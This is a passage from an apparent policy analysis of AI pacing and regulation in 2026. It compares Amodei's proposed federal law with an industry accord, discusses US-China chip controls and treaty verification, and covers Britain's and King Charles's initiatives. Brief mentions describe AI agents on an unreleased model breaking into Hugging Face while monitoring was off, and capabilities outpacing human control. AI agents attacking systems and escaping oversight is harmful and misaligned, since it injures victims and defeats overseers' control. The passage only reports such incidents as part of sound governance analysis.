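In a November essay, two months after signing an accord based on self-policing, Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves and outlined five principles for a federal law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The table compares these principles with the accord.

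| Principle | What Amodei's law would do | What the accord calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents | Internal monitoring during training and deployment |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies, or outsiders they license, test frontier models. The government could block training, internal use and release. | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no government power to block anything |
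| Embedded evaluators | Give evaluators roughly employee-like access at every frontier company | The same outside auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Make companies wait 60 to 90 days at first before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | Nothing |
| Pacing | Block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security | Nothing |

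The accord includes weaker, voluntary versions of assessment, auditing and outside evaluation but omits both measures designed to slow companies down. It does call for an independent board committee, which has no direct counterpart in the five principles. The accord covers only its signatories, whereas a law would bind every frontier company, including non-signatories such as Microsoft.

The request for power to block training and internal use goes further than Amodei's June proposal, which covered only deployment. Toh (2026) had argued in October, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

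The effect of a power to block models depends heavily on who holds it. A president who considers the danger a hoax could appoint officials who approve everything. He could also use the power against a company he dislikes, which might include Amodei's, since Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A company could then challenge a decision that ignored the process, but the process would not make reluctant officials block anything.

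Officials would also have a lot of discretion over the waiting period. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend it "substantially" beyond 60 to 90 days, which would give that agency great influence over the industry's pace.

### State laws and liability

Some members of Congress want a federal AI law to include preemption, which would stop states from making their own laws on the same subject. In 2025, supporters tried to pass a provision preempting state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He now says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

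Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models, though he would accept preemption on ordinary questions such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws. But if a federal law turned out to be weak and state laws were banned, only Congress could strengthen it, and Congress has been slow to act on AI.

Amodei thinks companies should pay for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. He also thinks obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued. If it did, a favourable audit could help a company avoid liability, and companies would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

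Under this standard, Hugging Face would have a fairly good case against OpenAI, which missed several warnings and left its monitoring off. A victim would have a weaker case if a company had taken every precaution experts recommended and its agents had broken in anyway. Strict liability would make the company pay in both cases. It would also give companies a reason to look for dangers that experts had missed, but Amodei wants to keep the existing rules.

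Amodei is asking for much more government intervention before any harm occurs than Anthropic wanted in California's SB 1047. A government that can block a training run has far more power over a lab than one that can only sue it after an accident.

### Too weak or too strong

Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles and the power to block models, but wants a longer waiting period and a compute cap instead of thresholds. He also doubts that the United States could make the risks very small mostly by itself, which he takes to be Amodei's view.

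*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal from November, is stricter in a different way, because it would have the government instead of the companies decide which models are dangerous. Within six months, science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define and publish hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, much as the Pentagon stations its own staff in weapons factories.

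The proposal would fill the largest gap in Amodei's fifth principle, which mentions thresholds without setting them. But it borrows from the way the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, which depends largely on how much radioactive material a site holds. Inspectors can measure that, while nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to escape control. Six months is enough to write a first set of levels, but probably not to make them reliable.

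According to the framework, legal protections written for makers of traditional military equipment can also shield AI companies when their models fail in defence work, even from risks the companies should have foreseen. If that is right, keeping the existing liability rules, as Amodei wants, would not be enough for military uses of AI.

Opponents of a law mainly argue that it is unnecessary because the companies have accepted responsibility. Huang says that no new laws are needed, and Sacks's reading of the accord supports the same view. Someone who distrusts regulation could reasonably want Congress to wait and see whether the companies meet their deadlines. Until June, Amodei himself thought that an early law would mostly produce pointless paperwork.

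Waiting is a problem because the accord will produce little evidence of whether self-policing works. Its auditors report to the company's board, and none of its four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. If nothing goes wrong for six months, outsiders won't know whether the controls worked or the company was lucky.

Trump's argument about China is better, but it applies to only part of Amodei's outline. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators would take some staff time but need not delay a model. A waiting period, a capability threshold or a decision to block a training run could reduce American companies' lead. Someone who shares Trump's worry could therefore accept the first three principles, without the power to block training runs, and reject the other two.

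### Congress after the midterms

Congress had passed no law on the pace of AI development by early December. Stanton describes federal legislation as largely stalled and Republicans as following Trump's lead. Some Republicans distrust the AI companies. Senator Hawley, for example, ruled out the antitrust exemption that would have made a voluntary slowdown easier.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November midterms and take control in January. Stanton reports that their leaders have joined calls for a bill to address public anxiety about AI, and quotes a view that voters had sent a message that they are "unhappy about AI". That anxiety includes fears of unemployment, cyberattacks and human extinction, so a party can respond to some of it, for example with a bill about jobs, without slowing frontier models.

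Even a party that controls Congress needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster on most bills, and two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. Any AI bill will therefore probably need Republican votes, and Trump's signature unless many Republicans vote to override him.

The accord helps supporters of regulation because Trump has already endorsed outside auditors, internal safety teams and board oversight, and the text he signed mentions future laws. He would find it hard to call a bill part of a conspiracy if it made those measures compulsory, defined who counts as independent and required companies to publish the results. A waiting period or a limit on capabilities is much less likely to become law while he is president, because it would slow American companies directly. Congress could attach AI provisions to a bill he wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill, but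 they would probably have to be modest.

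## China and a global agreement

A law passed by Congress would not bind Chinese companies, so the third step of Amodei's September plan deals with other governments. He wanted the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. China matters most because he considers its AI by far the most advanced of any autocracy's.

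In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to hold back China's AI development. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged the US not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against Chinese labs' distillation of American models.

### The China objection

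President Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, argue that the United States would lose its edge to China if it held its companies back. Leavy (2026) makes the same argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei largely shares the worry, and told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

Amodei fears that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He also fears that if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes both concerns from his September essay.

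Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Even with a better model, a country needs factories, minerals, energy and trained people to build drones, and China might be ahead in some of those whatever happens at the AI frontier. He would ask whether a lead helps attack or defence, whether it works outside benchmarks, and whether it lasts beyond the next release.

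These are good questions about a lead of a few months. They are less reassuring about hacking, which needs few factories, and Bauschard accepts that a large enough gap in hacking ability would be a serious strategic advantage. They also matter less if recursive self-improvement lets whoever is ahead at the right moment gain a permanent lead.

### How much slowing the lead allows

StanislavKrym quotes a passage Amodei wrote in November, which says American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Other estimates make the gap look smaller. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Qi also quotes JPMorgan's judgement that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the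 American frontier this summer, though the United States still leads.

The figures are compatible, because a difference of a few per cent between two models that score near the top of a test can represent many months of work. All of these comparisons depend mainly on models that outsiders can test. In November, Anthropic had a much stronger model inside the company than any it had released, and outsiders don't know what Chinese labs are holding back.

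A simple calculation shows what a lead of 6 to 12 months allows. Suppose the lead is *L* months, American companies slow to a fraction *f* of their present pace, and Chinese companies keep advancing at the pace the Americans used to. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month and runs out after

*L*/(1 − *f*) months.

A six-month lead lasts a year if the American companies work at half speed, and two years at three-quarters speed. Either way, when it runs out they are six months behind their original schedule. Slowing less makes the lead last longer, but the total delay can't exceed the lead. According to Bauschard, Amodei accepts this limit, since he wrote that democracies can slow only by as much as they are ahead.

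The table applies this to delays discussed earlier, using the AI Futures Project's rough estimates for the first two.

| Source of delay | Total delay | If the lead is 6 months | If the lead is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2–5 months | US still ahead by 1–4 months | US still ahead by 7–10 months |
| A 15% cap on capability research | About 12 months | China ahead by about 6 months | About level |
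| The extra time Amodei hoped for | 12–24 months | China ahead by 6–18 months | Level, or China ahead by up to 12 months |

The waiting period Amodei proposes fits within his own estimate of the lead over China, but the extra year or two he hoped for in September would outlast that lead unless something also slowed China down.

A slower American frontier might by itself slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have less to copy. Suppose that for every month American companies lose, Chinese companies lose *k* months. If the American lead is *L* months, the longest delay that keeps the United States level or ahead is *L*/(1 − *k*) months. If *k* were one half, a lead of 6 to 12 months would allow a delay of 12 to 24 months, the range Amodei wanted.

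Nobody has measured *k*. The post *America First* speculates that coordination among American labs alone might slow the frontier and still preserve their lead. It proposes finding out how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. This matters because the safe length of a slowdown depends on it.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want many years of slower development. They write that the American lead is "nowhere near that long" and conclude that an international agreement is probably required.

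### Chip controls and copying

Amodei proposes to widen the American lead by slowing China. He wrote that his measures, if the United States carried them out well, would widen it significantly over the next three to five years. If controls cut China's pace by a quarter, for example, American companies could also slow by a quarter and keep their lead for as long as the controls worked.

Anthropic had earlier drawn up two scenarios for 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops large-scale distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington fails to act or loosens the controls, and the Chinese Communist Party competes near the frontier. The first scenario would roughly double the time available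 for a slowdown, but it comes from a company that competes with Chinese labs and would gain from the controls.

Chinese executives have said the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. In May 2025, a Tencent vice-president called the shortage of chips and computing power the most severe problem.

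Those remarks are old for this field, and some technology has got past the controls. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

The US government has since closed one gap that Amodei named. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such computing power. The claim rests on unnamed sources, but if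 it is right, controls could slow at least one leading Chinese lab by far more than a quarter.

In November, Amodei also backed three export-control bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security.

Copying models through distillation is harder to police because it needs only accounts. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the week of Amodei's essay, three American security agencies called such copying "aggressive, malicious". China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation as groundless and said many AI companies use distillation (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have started to fall behind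 since American labs made distillation harder.

### Whether the controls make a deal harder

Chip controls and pacing support each other if only the United States slows down, because each month the controls add to the US lead gives American companies another month to work on safety. The two policies are harder to combine when the United States asks China to slow down too.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the problem to Castillo and Chan from Beijing's side. If Washington wants help with frontier safety while it restricts China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A limit that both countries accept would leave China behind for as long as it lasted, and the restrictions would then push it further behind.

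Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will never agree to be permanently second. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to get a deal that restrains both countries. On this view, the controls are a bargaining tool that works only if China believes signing will bring relief from them.

Amodei has not offered to relax export controls in return for China's agreement. In November he described his third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to sign an agreement. His stated aim of widening the lead over China is a further obstacle, because a Chinese official could fairly see a joint limit as a way to lock in that lead.

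Bauschard raises the more dangerous possibility that China could see a large American lead as a reason to act before it is too late. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became durable. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but it means that a longer lead could create risks as well as reduce them.

Chip controls are in tension with seeking an agreement with China, but they don't rule one out. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, and the two superpowers still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. But those treaties were between two sides of roughly comparable strength. A similar agreement on AI would probably require Washington to offer to relax at least some of the chip controls. Amodei could support keeping the controls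 while the United States slows down alone, then trading some of them for a limit that inspectors can check.

### How China responded

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay on 14 September, called for all parties to work together and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. A Global Times editorial was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

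People's Daily interviewed three Chinese specialists for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the gap with China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation when people see AI as deciding the fate of nations.

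State media chose these commentators, so their views are weak evidence of the range of Chinese opinion. Xiang nonetheless makes the same point that Lee made from New York's side of the argument, and it is correct but limited. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, was more cynical, saying in Qi's report that "no company will actually slow down." He was wrong about short delays, since Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back some training.

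Chinese officials have also raised concerns about AI's risks. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) adds that a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. In Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), Chinese experts argued that even the winner of a race could not escape the risks. Amodei gives a similar reason for wanting a global agreement.

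Chinese companies said less, but Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, responded in a personal blog post on 13 September, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates and discusses. Liu expects AI to match his own specialist programming within six months to a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. Coxon gave much the same reason for his former colleagues' behaviour. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the technology, and he likened Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

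DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it, and comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive. Zhang, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks many Chinese readers miss how sincerely Americans such as Amodei hold their beliefs, and look for a coordinated plot instead. In her view, the Chinese technologists who know the American AI community best are starting to see only hostility to China in it. That is a real drawback of the way Amodei made his case, because a joint limit would need people like Liu to help carry it out. No Chinese lab is known to have agreed to slow down.

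### Talks between the two governments

At a summit in late September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei applauded the incident channel and linked to the White House fact sheet. The channel does not slow AI development, but it could help if AI agents in one country attacked computers in the other and each government had to work out whether the attack was deliberate.

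Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

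Both governments can endorse the principle of human control without changing how fast their companies work, but the dialogue could still become useful. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use it to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Engineers could start developing verification methods before either government agrees to a limit.

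Wider efforts have not produced a limit either. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, but it sets no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He did not specify how fast AI development should proceed.

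### Checking a limit across borders

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical tools could let both countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other, as inspection tools did for nuclear agreements. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Lifland names as one possible model for a deal. It would work roughly as follows:

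1. Countries declare their AI chips, and inspectors track new ones from the factory. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to watch.
2. Owners move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared data centre that inspectors can monitor.
3. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. The treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and companies must report smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>.
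4. National laws ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies help to catch violations.

A secret cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so the cluster would manage about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a year. The limit is also far below what frontier models generally use, so this draft would halt frontier training. Governments that wanted to slow frontier training rather than halt it could keep the inspections and set a higher limit.

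Counting chips works best if the first count is right. Even honest sales records leave out smuggled chips, so the leaks Feith described would make a treaty harder to verify as well as weaken the export controls. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* raises the worry that a country could legally stockpile chips while a limit was in force, then use them all if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors who see a data centre's work in detail might also learn valuable training methods, which neither government would want to reveal to the other.

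Better algorithms are a deeper problem. If training became five times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in just under three years, and inspectors who counted operations would miss it. The draft bans some research for this reason, but research on a few chips is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but warned that new methods could weaken it.

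The National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, argues that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy (NIPP, 2026). This objection doesn't defeat the draft, which counts chips, one of those inputs. But it does explain why countries would give up more by limiting AI than by limiting missiles. The chips that train a dangerous model also run software for hospitals and banks, so a government that caps chips loses some of that use too.

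Amodei's preferred methods would be even harder to verify in another country, because inspectors would have to read a lab's internal logs or test its unreleased models. It is hard to imagine Anthropic giving Chinese officials the access it gives METR, or DeepSeek giving Americans similar access. A cap on computing power is therefore more realistic for an agreement with China, even though Amodei prefers thresholds at home.

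## Britain's reaction and the King's meeting with AI leaders

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, which gives it a chance to broker an agreement within a group that includes both the United States and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants common safety standards and independent checks on AI companies. His plans so far do not include a slowdown or a British law on frontier models. King Charles has separately brought AI executives together to discuss principles, an effort that began before Amodei published his essay.

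### Burnham's response

Later in September, Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain should act as an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global standards for developing frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described him as heading for conflict with President Trump, who had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Burnham argued that Britain suited the role because it is America's closest ally and also works with the European Union, China, India and Brazil. Chinese officials might want a different broker because of Britain's closeness to Washington.

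By late November Burnham was more alarmed. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange, which began when Byrne asked about companies using AI to improve AI.

Burnham read out parts of de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They direct the institute, a government research organisation that evaluates frontier models. They wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace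 human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

This usefully supports Amodei's claim that AI is advancing faster than its safeguards, because it comes from people who evaluate models and do not sell them. But they hedged it heavily, and neither passage that Burnham read out recommends slowing down. Burnham's own alarm is weaker evidence, because he told the MPs that it came partly from conversations with the labs. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November, two days before Amodei published his second essay, and planned to speak to Altman.

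Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails, which Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of, and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how well developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI does good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

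Amodei's November proposals for an American law also include incident reports and independent checks. Burnham told the MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", but the written version leaves this out. Such an arrangement would be close to Amodei's first step. None of the guardrails resembles Amodei's waiting period or his capability thresholds, the two measures that would slow companies down.

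The guardrail on bad actors could cause problems for open models, which anyone can download. Burnham said developers should focus on getting their models into the hands of good actors, but he did not say whether he wanted to restrict open models.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes G20 leaders will approve a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

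Countries should find it easy to agree on the basic principle. Burnham wants them to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and China's account of the Shenzhen talks had already used almost the same words. The institute's standards matter more because they would have to specify what control requires.

The G20 cannot enforce what its members agree, and it normally works by consensus, so Trump could block a compact he disliked. Burnham seemed to have him in mind when he told the MPs that he was borrowing Trump's word "guardrails" so that everyone would be "talking the same language". Trump has already accepted voluntary monitoring and outside auditors in the White House Accord, so a compact limited to monitoring and audits might win American support. It would add little to what the American companies have already promised, but it could extend similar expectations to Chinese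 companies.

The period covered by Amodei's botnet forecast ends two months before the summit, so if he is right, the leaders would sign the compact after the danger had arrived.

### What Britain is doing at home

Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. His government has also promised another £500 million for testing frontier models, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how it would divide the money.

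Much of this responds to cyberattacks carried out with AI. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions late that month suggested the use of AI tools. The attackers presumably used existing models, so slowing the development of new ones would not have stopped them.

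The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also cover data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computer systems, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill mostly protects potential victims of cyber attacks, and would not make Anthropic or OpenAI prove that a new model was safe.

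Keir Starmer's new Labour government had earlier promised something closer to that. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) included a pledge to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. By May 2026 the pledge was no longer in the government's programme, as the privacy association IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted. Burnham inherited that programme from Starmer, and his November announcement did not revive the pledge.

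For now he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute would depend on the companies' goodwill for access, as METR does at Anthropic.

A British law could improve on that, but only up to a point. Parliament could require tests of any model sold in Britain, but an American lab could delay the model's British release and keep using the model in its own research. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be easier for Parliament to regulate.

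### The meeting at Dumfries House

On 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay, King Charles hosted about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, Scotland. The meeting was not a response to the essay. Politico had already reported the plans when Stan (2026) described them in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* on 8 September, four days before the essay and some hours before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic.

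The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting with three other bodies. *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology in the* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as the King's Trust, the King's Foundation and the Sustainable Markets Initiative. It is unclear when they started planning. *King Charles poses as 'neutral convenor' in AI leaders huddle in Scotland* (The News International, 2026) reports that a royal source told The Sunday Times the King wanted to offer a neutral space and to ask whether a set of principles would help.

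Chan (2026), in *The king and AI*, places these people at the meeting:

| Person | Position |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia |
| Demis Hassabis | Chairman of Google DeepMind |
| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer of OpenAI |
| Kanishka Narayan | Britain's AI minister |

Buckingham Palace also expected a representative of Anthropic, whom Chan does not name. Politico's source had listed Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, among the guests, but he declined to comment. Narayan's presence shows that the government took an interest, but it is unclear whether he supported slowing AI down.

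The King told the guests that the substance and pace of AI development were "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He praised what AI could do for medicine, then asked them to urgently consider the "existential dangers" of the technology falling into the wrong hands. "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" he said. He also wanted them to consider how to build "international cooperation and consensus" on using AI safely.

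That last request overlaps with Amodei's proposal that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, but the King did not ask anyone to slow down. He did refer, at least indirectly, to the week's news. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the technology's creators were "now increasingly warning" about it. The King had not called the meeting because of the essay, but the debate may well have affected what he said there.

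The guests did not settle that debate, and none of the executives publicly committed to any change. Huang, speaking after the King, repeated his view that companies should hold back unsafe products and keep engineering. Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) within a few years. Friar called for joint work on safety.

### What the King can and cannot do

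Charles is a constitutional monarch, so elected politicians hold the political power and he stays out of party politics. He cannot propose a law on AI, order a company to admit evaluators or set Britain's position at the G20. *King's Speech 2026* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that ministers write even the King's Speech, in which he announces the government's plans to Parliament. He therefore read out the promise to regulate the most powerful models in 2024 and a programme without it in 2026, regardless of his own views.

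The King can bring together people who might not otherwise meet. A royal official told Politico that the King wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate" and would not offer his own views. His speech went a little further, because calling the pace of AI deeply concerning is an opinion, and so in effect is asking whether people need more control before it is too late. He kept within the usual limits by naming no company or country and recommending no policy.

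Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that the prestige of Buckingham Palace helped attract the guests, and that Britain could be an independent voice because it does not lead the AI race (*King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Associated Press report on ABC News, 2026). The attendance partly supports him, since both Huang, who opposes a slowdown, and Hassabis, who broadly favours one, came.

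But prestige gives companies little reason to keep a promise that costs them money. The companies known to have taken part in September were also all American or American-owned, which limited their ability to build international consensus. Ditchley has included Chinese participants before, in a discussion held to prepare for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit.

### The principles published in December

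On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation answered the King's question about principles by publishing the ten Dumfries House Principles, which it had developed through confidential discussions since the September meeting. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed. Burnham and Hassabis attended a reception the King held at Buckingham Palace the same day.

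*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the summit's 10 principles. They call AI an essential engine of human progress and call for it to serve people and the environment and to be safe, honest and transparent by design. Under the principles, humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology. Others cover fulfilling work, access to education and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens.

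The principle most relevant to pacing is that prudence at the frontier is "common sense". Amodei could cite it to support his training delay, and Huang could accept it without changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The principles recognise "potential existential risks" but do not specify how much prudence those risks require.

Ditchley says it wanted to describe values and limits against which people can judge their choices as AI raises new dilemmas, not to prescribe a system of regulation. Its announcement presents the companies' people as contributors, not signatories, so a company that ignored the principles would not clearly be breaking its word. The vagueness does have a legal advantage, since the subscribers suing over an alleged slowdown pact can make very little use of a shared belief in prudence.

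Hassabis liked that the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Others might see that as its main weakness, because the companies already agree in general terms that AI should be safe but disagree about who should be able to stop them.

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI's work with governments, went further than the principles, saying that companies building AI must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, that is what Amodei asked for in September, but Osborne did not say what OpenAI would do differently.

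Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the ten principles and said it was now up to engineers to put them into practice. He wanted clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, continued testing as systems change, and the means to intervene when something goes wrong. An auditor could check whether a company had done those things more easily than whether it had followed the principles.
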